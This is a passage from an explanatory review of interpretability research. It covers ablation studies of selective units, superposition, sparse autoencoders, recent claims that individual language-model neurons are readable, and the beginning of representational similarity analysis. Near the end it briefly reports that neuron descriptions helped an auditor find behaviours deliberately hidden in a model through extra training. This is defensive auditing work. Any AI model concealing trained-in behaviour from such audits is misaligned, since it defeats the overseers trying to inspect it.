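A unit with a low score can still carry a lot of information. If a unit's activities for the five classes are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, its activity could distinguish all of them, yet its selectivity is only 0.33. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activity reveals about the class, and got similar results. The index also doesn't account for a unit's outgoing connections, so a unit can score close to 1 and have almost no influence on the output.

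### Little relation to overall performance

Morcos and colleagues studied three networks. One classified handwritten digits. Another, an 11-layer convolutional network (one built from filters, like VGG-19), sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. The largest had 50 layers and sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. In the convolutional networks, the team treated all the outputs of one filter as a single unit.

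The researchers held each unit's activity at zero, which did less harm than holding it at its average, and measured how much the network's error on new images rose. The rank correlation between this increase and the unit's selectivity would be 1 if more selective units always mattered more. It was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, where removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. In the ImageNet network, too, selective units were no more important than the rest.

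Other results in the paper suggested that networks that perform well rely less on single units. The team trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, and the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, a widely used training technique that rescales the activity of units, made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might be harmful, and that finding the image that most excites each unit may be a misleading way to understand a network.

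### Large losses on single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy doesn't show most of the damage caused by removing a unit. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

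The overall effect is small because overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class when every class has the same number of test pictures. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 therefore lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, and small gains on unrelated classes can cancel that.

The bed unit was not exceptional. More than half of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer caused a loss of over 10 points on at least one class when removed, although none lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. The worst-hit of 365 classes will always show some loss, so for comparison Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of the layer's units instead of single units. The worst-hit class then lost less accuracy. The largest losses are also too big to be sampling accidents, since each class had 200 test pictures and a 23-point loss amounts to 46 of them.

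They then examined whether a unit's selectivity predicts which class depends on it most. They fitted a simple statistical model to three trained copies of AlexNet, using each unit's selectivity for each class, and tested it on the units of two other copies. The model predicted the most dependent class correctly 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. Selectivity is therefore informative, but the prediction was wrong for most units. The bed unit suggests one reason, since "bed" is not one of the 365 scenes and the class that depended on the unit most was the youth hostel, not the bedroom.

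### Importance for a class and for the whole task

Both studies found that removing more selective units tended to lower overall accuracy less. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units caused larger losses on the worst-affected class. A hypothetical example of two units in a network with 100 classes shows how both can be true.

| | Loss on the worst-hit class | Loss on each of the other 99 classes | Overall loss |
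|---|---|---|---|
| Selective unit | 50 points | 0 points | 0.5 points |
| Unselective unit | 2 points | 2 points | 2 points |

The unselective unit is four times as important for the whole task, but the selective unit is 25 times as important for a single class. In a network with many units of both kinds, removing a selective unit would tend to cause a smaller overall loss, even though every selective unit was necessary. Meyes and colleagues found both kinds in their digit classifier, and some units that did not matter at all.

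How much a class depends on single units also varies with how the network is trained. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout for half the units in its last convolutional layer, the losses in accuracy on single classes became much smaller, and batch normalisation reduced them too. The basic AlexNet had no batch normalisation, but Morcos and colleagues normally used it in their convolutional networks, which may therefore have contained fewer units like the bed unit.

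Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, proposed another explanation for why selective units can appear unimportant. Early layers tend to contain unselective units that all later layers rely on. Units in later layers tend to be more selective, and many of them duplicate one another. If a researcher pools all the layers, selective units will appear unimportant, even if the more selective units within each layer matter more than the others. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

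Amjad and colleagues tested this on networks without convolutions, trained on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. They ranked the neurons by selectivity and removed more and more of them in that order, to allow for redundancy. When they ranked neurons across the whole network, selectivity predicted the damage poorly. Within single layers, removing the most selective neurons generally did more harm than removing random ones, but the relation was weak in networks trained with batch normalisation or with a different activation function. Amjad and colleagues think Simpson's paradox resolves the conflict with Morcos and colleagues. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues had also looked at each layer of their convolutional networks separately and found no positive relation.

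Any measure of selectivity that considers units one at a time would miss the importance of some units. Suppose a picture belongs to class 1 if exactly one of two neurons is active, and to class 2 if both or neither are. If the four combinations are equally common, each neuron is active for half of the pictures in each class, so its selectivity is zero. Yet if the network loses either one of the neurons, it can only guess the class.

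### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a unit that the rest of the network learned to expect. It cannot show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore made selectivity something they could set. Training adjusts a network's connections to minimise a quantity called the loss, and they added a term to it:

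loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

When the selectivity weight α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces it, and when α is positive, training increases it. Twenty networks were trained for each setting, and the selectivity term was not applied to the output layer because its units have to be selective.

| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
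|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | From 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 5 | Down 0.5 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | Down about 1 point |

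Raising selectivity did much more harm. In ResNet18, even the smallest increase tested lowered accuracy significantly, and the largest reduced it to about 25%.

The penalty could reduce selectivity in single units but leave it in combinations of units. Even if no single unit responds mainly to cats, a weighted sum of many units might, and the next layer could use that sum. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted sums with the highest selectivity and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the highest achievable selectivity hardly changed. Outside those two layers, the networks had therefore mostly lost selectivity instead of moving it into combinations of units.

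This is better evidence about cause and effect than a correlation across units, but the penalty may have changed more than selectivity. Many constraints on training improve accuracy on new images, so the two-point gain could come from some other effect of the penalty. The finding that networks can classify well with very little selectivity does not depend on what caused the gain.

This finding is also compatible with the one about the bed unit, because a property can be essential to how a particular system performs a task without being necessary for the task in general. An ordinary AlexNet relies on the bed unit to recognise youth hostels, but another network might recognise them equally well without any such unit.

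It is puzzling that networks develop selective units if they can do without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 as it learned ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images. Over the next few passes it fell in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last ones. A strong penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers impaired learning when applied from the start, but had little effect on performance when introduced after the first pass or later.

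Ranadive and colleagues conclude that many selective units in a trained network are left over from an early stage of learning. When they removed units from the fully trained network, the most selective units mattered less than randomly chosen ones in the early and middle layers, but more in the last layers. A unit's selectivity may therefore reflect how the network learned rather than how it works now.

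Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) reported a similar result in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*. Deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance, while deleting unselective units reduced it. But networks with both kinds of unit performed best, so the team rejected the conclusion that selective units are useless.

### Beyond image classifiers

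Leavitt and Morcos warn that they tested only convolutional networks trained to classify images. Even in these networks, findings about class selectivity may not apply to other kinds of selectivity. They cite work by Ukita, which found that removing units highly selective for orientation, the angle of an edge or bar, harmed classification more than removing less selective ones. Orientation is closer than image class to what Hubel and Wiesel measured in cats.

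Language models have no fixed set of classes, so researchers compare a unit's responses to different kinds of text. The results vary with the task. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ablating the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical phenomenon lowered performance by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. But ablation did not cause larger drops for the phenomena that engaged the same units most consistently across different sets of sentences.

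Jamaa and colleagues found that the units a localiser selected were no more important than others for reasoning about other people's beliefs. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports a more positive result across 20 language models and several localisers. It found that the selected units generally contributed to pragmatic tasks, which require working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. It compared them with the least active units. A wider range of test stories, which Jamaa and colleagues had recommended, may explain part of the difference, though the tasks and models also differed.

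Some of these effects may come from the ablation itself. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) criticizes AlKhamissi and colleagues for ablating "language units" by setting them to zero. A few units in a language model have extreme activity, and zeroing them could disrupt the whole model even if they have nothing to do with language.

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) scored neurons by their estimated effect on the output, much as Han and colleagues did. Ablating the neurons with the highest scores for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models tested. Ablating those with the highest scores for English did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese. With a different scoring method, English gave the clear result instead of Chinese.

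Selective neurons can also be important. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for "Rosetta neurons", whose activity closely matches that of a neuron in a separately trained model. These neurons are more selective than the rest, and the gap widens in larger models. In the small language model Pythia-160M, 2,672 of the 36,864 neurons of the same type were Rosetta neurons. Setting them all to zero harmed the model's text prediction much more than zeroing an equal number of other neurons from the same layers. However, the researchers chose these neurons because they recur across models, so we can't tell from this experiment whether their selectivity made them important.

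### Reading single-cell recordings

Lindsay takes the findings from artificial networks as a warning about single-cell tuning. She thinks neuroscientists came to rely on it partly because they could once record only one neuron at a time. The studies she cites in support include Morcos and colleagues and Amjad and colleagues but not Zhou and colleagues, whose results make the case less one-sided. The positive relation that Amjad and colleagues found within layers also doesn't fit her view that selectivity matters little.

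Morcos and colleagues cite similar evidence from studies of brains, in which researchers could accurately read out task information from groups of individually unselective neurons. A neuroscientist who analyses only the well-tuned cells in a recording would leave these neurons out. In the artificial networks, unselective units often mattered most for overall performance.

If Zhou and colleagues had measured only the image classifier's overall accuracy, they would have dismissed the bed unit as unimportant. An experimenter who silences face-selective neurons and then gives an animal a general test of vision could make the same mistake. The test has to include both faces and other objects, because the damage may be greatest for something other than the cells' preferred stimulus.

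Some neuroscientists defend single-cell recording on different grounds. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that tuning can reveal which algorithm a system uses. In its example, a small artificial network has to sort four data points into two groups. The network can read the answer from one coordinate of the points or work it out from a combination of the others. When the groups lie far apart along that one coordinate, the network learns to read it and represents the points with two neurons. When they lie close together, it learns the other solution and uses one neuron for each point. The neurons' tuning therefore shows which solution the network has learned.

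The paper's real example is dopamine neurons, whose activity helped persuade researchers that the brain uses temporal difference learning, in which an animal keeps correcting its predictions of reward. This defence is compatible with the ablation results because it concerns what tuning reveals about a procedure, not how much damage losing a cell would do. It also depends on having candidate procedures to choose between. If the brain uses temporal difference learning, some part of it should calculate the error in its reward predictions, so finding neurons that track this error supports that account.

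## Whether single neurons in trained networks have readable jobs

Researchers studying dopamine neurons already had a candidate signal to look for, but nobody has a list of candidates for the neurons in a language model, which may have millions of them. A researcher therefore has to start from a neuron's behaviour and try to describe its job. Early work on image networks made this look feasible. By 2023 much of the field had turned to other methods, and in late 2026 several researchers argued that it had given up on single neurons too soon.

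Their dispute involves three claims. The first is that a neuron has a describable trigger, meaning that a short phrase covers the inputs that make it fire. The second is that it has a describable effect, meaning that a short phrase covers what its firing does to the output. The third and most ambitious is that a set of such descriptions explains the model. On the 6502, a few transistors had a describable trigger, because they switched more often at certain levels of pixel brightness, but their effect in the circuit was unrelated to brightness.

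### A neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, was the standard test case in early mechanistic interpretability. Researchers looked for the pictures that made each neuron fire most strongly, and for some neurons these pictures had an obvious theme, such as curves or dog snouts. But one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

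A polysemantic neuron responds to more than one subject, so its activity alone does not show which of them is in the picture. Identifying the subject requires combining that activity with the activity of other neurons, which later layers can do but a researcher who reads one neuron at a time cannot. In the last layer of InceptionV1, almost every neuron appeared polysemantic.

### More features than neurons

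The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, adds the condition that strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the associated behaviour.

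Two neurons can store three features, for example A, B and C. Each feature has its own pattern of activity, which can be drawn as an arrow on a plane, with the three arrows 120 degrees apart. To check for a feature, the next layer takes a weighted sum of the two neurons' activities, using the coordinates of that feature's arrow as the weights.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
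|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

If the next layer treats negative readings as zero, it recovers any single feature perfectly. When A and B occur together, it detects both but at half strength. In general,

reading for feature i = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} x_j (w_i · w_j)

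Here x_i is the strength of feature i and w_i is its arrow, which has length 1. The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small if few features are present at once, or if the arrows are nearly at right angles. A network with thousands of neurons has room for far more nearly perpendicular arrows than it has neurons, so it could store many extra features with little interference.

This would be a problem for anyone who tries to interpret single neurons. Neuron 2 in the example is positive for B and negative for C, but B and C need not be related. The network could have arranged the arrows in many other ways that work equally well, so knowing which features share a neuron reveals almost nothing about how the network works.

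Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, however. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three others. In the simplest, a network has no more features than neurons, but the features' directions do not line up with individual neurons. If cats produce the activity (1, 1) in two neurons and cars produce (1, −1), the first neuron fires for both. The two directions are still perpendicular, so the next layer can separate cats from cars without interference. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is therefore weak evidence for superposition on its own.

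### Low scores and a second network

Neurons in language models looked even less promising. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a small one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project used language models to explain the neurons of language models and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls both results in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026).

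Bricken and colleagues turned to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activity as a larger set of rarely active features. In its basic form, it takes the activity x of a group of neurons and calculates

f = max(0, W_e x + b)

x̂ = W_d f + c

where f lists the strengths of the features and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild the original activity from them. Training adjusts the tables of weights W_e and W_d and the constants b and c to minimise

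|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activity. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. In the example above, a successful autoencoder would convert the activity of the two neurons into three features that correspond to A, B and C. Bricken and colleagues extracted many interpretable features from their one-layer model, and much of the field adopted the method.

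Sparse autoencoders have drawbacks. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out that researchers who read neurons directly don't need a second trained network in between, can remove those neurons to test what they do, and can repeat the reading on another model of the same design. Sparse autoencoders also lose information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing the activity at one point in a language model with the best autoencoders' reconstruction of it usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) calls the features underdetermined, because a model's activity can be broken down in more than one way. Autoencoders can also produce interpretable-looking features from untrained networks.

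### Cammarata's second look

Cammarata helped assemble the early evidence against reading neurons. He and Chris Olah, working on InceptionV1, found the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition to the field. In October 2026 he argued that they had misread it. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the conclusion that researchers can understand neural networks. That interest is not specific to neurons, since Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* lists sparse autoencoders among the field's current methods.

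In the circuit, a car detector in one layer seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons in the next. Cammarata and Olah took this to mean that the network stored the car in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. This is a strong objection, because the stored signal is useless to the network if nothing retrieves it. He adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind.

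He also has a new explanation for the neuron that responds to cats and cars. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article of 19 October, he thinks it detects a V shape that both share. If so, the neuron should also fire for V shapes on other objects, and not fire when something hides the V on a cat's face. Predictions like these matter because an ingenious observer can find something in common between almost any two kinds of picture.

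Cammarata's experiments with retrained networks are harder to dismiss. He attributes the hard-to-interpret neurons in InceptionV1's last layer to flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. When he added newer techniques that help deep layers learn, without changing the network's size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories. For example, a small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. This counts against the idea that networks pack unrelated features together when they run short of neurons, which predicts that the smallest networks would have the most arbitrary mixtures.

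Other work supports the idea that readability depends on a network's design. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that keeps only its strongest activations. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons from the texts that activated it most, then used only that description to sort 20 other texts, half of which activated the neuron. It sorted 86.6% of the texts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. This was 43% better than for a conventional model that predicts text equally well, which implies a score of about 61% for that model. That low score fits poorly with the idea that ordinary networks are already readable, though a better explainer than GPT-4o-mini might have raised it.

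There is also a theoretical reason to expect some readable neurons. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that the most efficient code assigns each underlying variable its own neuron, under assumptions that include a limit on total activity and a ban on negative activity. The second assumption is reasonable for brain cells, which cannot fire a negative number of times, but neurons in many current language models can have negative activity.

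### The 90% estimate and its critics

Because of those negative values, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each one a pole. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

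The offshoots come from a process that Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture, although each step makes sense. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It seemed to have some unrelated jobs too, until the team noticed that it often fired just before the word "boat". Their tool had missed this because it analysed only the preceding text.

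Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how weak an activation must be before the team ignores it, and on what counts as one thing. He would count a neuron that fires strongly for Donald Trump and weakly for MAGA hats as having one job, but a stricter judge might count two. The contrast with the 1.7% from 2023 also means less than it seems to, because the model, the tools and the measure have all changed. Even when a neuron's history makes sense, there may be no simple description of what makes it fire. The path from "iy" to "do it yourself" explains how one neuron came to respond to both, but a person would still need to list both to predict when it fires.

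Other researchers were unconvinced, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would give the public too optimistic a view of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability.

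Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because they concern different claims. A researcher could label 90% of the neurons in a model and still understand very little of what the model does with them. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his argument too far, and that nobody knows how much combinations of neurons matter. Potts's complaint was fairer in October than it would be now, because Goodfire has followed the essay with systematic tests.

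### Predicting and imitating a neuron

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, published those tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so their results do not directly check the 90% estimate. This model is a mixture of experts, which divides most of its neurons into groups called experts. A router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of these experts, and an additional shared expert processes every token.

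To test whether weak activations matter, the researchers first kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts for each token and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by just 2.9%. This helps people trying to describe neurons, because the descriptions fit best when a neuron fires strongly. But an average can hide large drops in performance on particular tasks, as it did for the bed unit in AlexNet. Bushnaq's criticism of sparse autoencoder studies also applies here, since a small rise in loss can be equivalent to undoing a lot of training when the loss is already low.

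Tigges and colleagues then traced what activates each neuron and which later parts of the network use its output. They grouped each neuron's activations into "modes", each with its own pattern of causes and uses. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons are polysemantic, but those neurons had few enough modes to list.

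Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. The team tested the descriptions in several ways.

| Test of the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Imitate the neuron's activity token by token, where it fires strongly | Recovers 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron |
| Write new text that activates the neuron | Stronger activity than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

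The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. A description that mentioned only ships would distinguish a passage about the *Titanic* from a cake recipe, but not from a passage about the *Lusitania*. Most neurons also rarely fire strongly. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in 1,000, and a judge using the description correctly classifies 95% of the passages that strongly activate it and 95% of those that don't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 that strongly activate the neuron but would also wrongly select about 5,000 others.

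Writing new text from the description is a better test of the trigger, because nobody selected that text from existing examples. The test does not show that the description covers everything the neuron responds to. Morcos and colleagues gave the same warning about finding the image that most excites a unit.

The imitation test is the most demanding of the three. Jonas and Kording's strict standard for understanding a part was knowing it well enough to replace it with a synthetic one. Here, a plain-English description reproduced much of a neuron's effect, but only where the neuron was strongly active. It recovered 73% of the damage for one neuron, but that result may not hold if descriptions replace thousands of neurons at once, because small errors in each could build up from layer to layer.

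### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron can fire for unrelated reasons but always do the same thing, a case that tests of triggers do not cover. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found such a neuron in layer 28 of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It helps the model answer "John" both when a prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when a prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's triggers look like an arbitrary mixture of computer security and the Bible, and an automated description of them does not mention John.

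Shone, who did the work in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, and Dunlap, who works there, read neurons by their effects as well as their triggers. The neurons in question belong to the MLP layers, and what each one adds to the model's running sum is

contribution = a × w

where a is its activity on the current input and w is a list of numbers that training has fixed. A neuron can therefore push the running sum in only one direction, or in the exact opposite direction when a is negative. (The John neuron adds "John" when its activity is negative.) However many triggers it has, it has at most two immediate effects.

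The effects may still be unreadable, because w could combine several concepts, and under superposition it often would. Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to interpret these outputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Shone and Dunlap also answered two other objections to reading neurons. One came from earlier studies, which had suggested that a model represents a concept differently from one layer to the next, so that a neuron's output would mean different things in different layers. To test this, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

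The remaining objection was that models spread each fact over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so they conclude that a fact can be both distributed and readable. This is reassuring for anyone trying to find out where a fact comes from, but a list of related concepts doesn't show how the model recalls the fact. Neurons for baseball, Pittsburgh and old photographs could all help a model recall which sport Honus Wagner played, and a researcher would still have to work out which of them the answer depends on and in what order.

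McGrath and colleagues and Patrawala and colleagues found that later layers react to earlier ones, so a neuron's immediate effect may also differ from its final effect. For example, a neuron can push the running sum towards "John" while a later layer pushes it back.

In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested practical uses of neurons. They chose neurons by their triggers and effects, without training anything, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' outputs to a model changed its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor discover behaviours that someone had hidden in a model through extra training. These results show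 that neuron descriptions are useful for finding and changing things in a model, which does not require being able to explain the whole model.

### Larger models use more neurons per word

Even if every neuron had a simple description, the descriptions might be hard to use if too many neurons were active at once. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) noted that the sparsity results of Tigges and colleagues all came from one model, and examined 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every neuron processes every token, and six were mixtures of experts. For each model, inneratom-ai measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%, the rise Tigges and colleagues had reported.

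Larger dense models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. The number rose in the other three dense families too.

| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
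|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the original result depended on how Tigges and colleagues counted. They left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it and applied their rule, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. A more efficient rule, which ranks all the active neurons together, lowered this to 12%.

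The router may also make the experts' neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends only computer code to one expert, a neuron there can respond only to code, even if it would also respond to other text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

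The study counted neurons without interpreting them, so its results don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one main job. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate. The counts are relevant to whether describing individual neurons would explain the model. At ten words per neuron, describing every neuron that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token would take nearly three million words.

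Explaining one particular answer may require far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for tracing which neurons contribute to a given output. They found that MLP neurons give as sparse an account as the features of sparse autoencoders.

### From descriptions to an explanation

Accurate descriptions of single neurons can still leave out how the neurons work together. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet with principal components, which are weighted sums of all the neurons chosen to capture as much of the variation in their activity as possible. Explanations based on single neurons reflected the network's function less completely and were harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues studied the same type of network when they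 found the bed unit, whose trigger and effect on particular classes can both be described. Such units can therefore exist in a network that represents much of its information in combinations of neurons. AlexNet is an old design, and Cammarata's results with InceptionV1 suggest that neurons in a newer network might do better in the same comparison.

Descriptions of neurons also depend on the texts researchers use to derive them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that nobody knows whether the methods apply to leading companies' models, whose designs are secret. testingthewaters adds that interpretability was originally meant, in part, to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike those seen in training. A description that fits a neuron's activity on ordinary text may miss what the neuron does in such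 situations, and a rare mode could be the important one even if it hardly affects the average loss.

Each of the 6502 microprocessor's 3,510 transistors connects two wires when the voltage at its gate is high. A list describing every transistor this way would be correct, but it would not explain how the chip computes, because it would not mention instructions, registers or addition. Descriptions of neurons in language models are more informative, since "adds John" already relates to the subject of the text. But a neuron in a model that adds 27 and 15 might be accurately described as "fires for sums that end in 2", which leaves open whether the model carried a 1, rotated a helix or had memorized the answer.

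## Representational similarity analysis between brains and artificial networks

Comparing an artificial network with a brain would be hard even with a description of every neuron, because nobody knows which artificial neuron, if any, corresponds to which cell. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing which stimuli two systems treat as similar. Neuroscientists often use it to judge whether a network is a good model of some part of the brain. Jonas and Kording did not test RSA on the 6502, so the evidence on how well it works comes mostly from artificial networks.

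### From patterns of activity to a table of distances

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini proposed the method in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). In *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models* (2009), Kriegeskorte doubts that neurons match exactly even between two animals of the same species. He compares the animals' activity patterns to fingerprints, which differ between people although the fingers do the same job.

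One way around the problem is to predict each recorded neuron's response from a weighted sum of all the model's units, but fitting the weights takes a lot of data. With 4,000 units and 300 neurons, there would be 1.2 million weights to fit, whereas RSA in its basic form has none.

Researchers often measure the distance between the responses to two stimuli as 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity, which is 0 if the patterns are perfectly correlated, 1 if they are uncorrelated and 2 if they are opposite. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n stimuli, so 96 pictures produce 4,560 distances. The rows and columns of the resulting dissimilarity matrix represent stimuli, not units, so matrices from a monkey, a person and an artificial network have the same layout for the same stimuli.

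The researcher then correlates the two systems' distances. To test whether the correlation could be due to chance, they shuffle the stimulus labels of one matrix thousands of times and recalculate the correlation each time. An ordinary significance test would be misleading because the distances are not independent. With 96 pictures, each picture contributes to 95 distances.

Similar comparisons began with artificial networks. Kriegeskorte notes that Laakso and Cottrell correlated distances between small networks in 2000. In an early success with brains, researchers compared cell recordings from monkeys with brain scans of people who saw the same pictures. The pictures fell into similar categories in both species, but the human region distinguished human faces better, and the monkey region distinguished monkey and ape faces better.

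Kriegeskorte's intuitive description of RSA, that it compares the information two systems represent rather than their activity patterns, is only partly right.

### Four shapes and three systems

Three hypothetical systems are each shown a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. In the balanced system, one neuron responds to shape and another to colour, and each has an activity of either 0 or 1. The colour-heavy system is the same except that its colour neuron has an activity of either 0 or 3. The colour-only system has the same colour neuron as the colour-heavy one, but its shape neuron never responds. The squared distance between two stimuli is the sum of the squared differences in each neuron's activity.

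| Pair of stimuli | Balanced | Colour-heavy | Colour-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, red circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Blue square, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |

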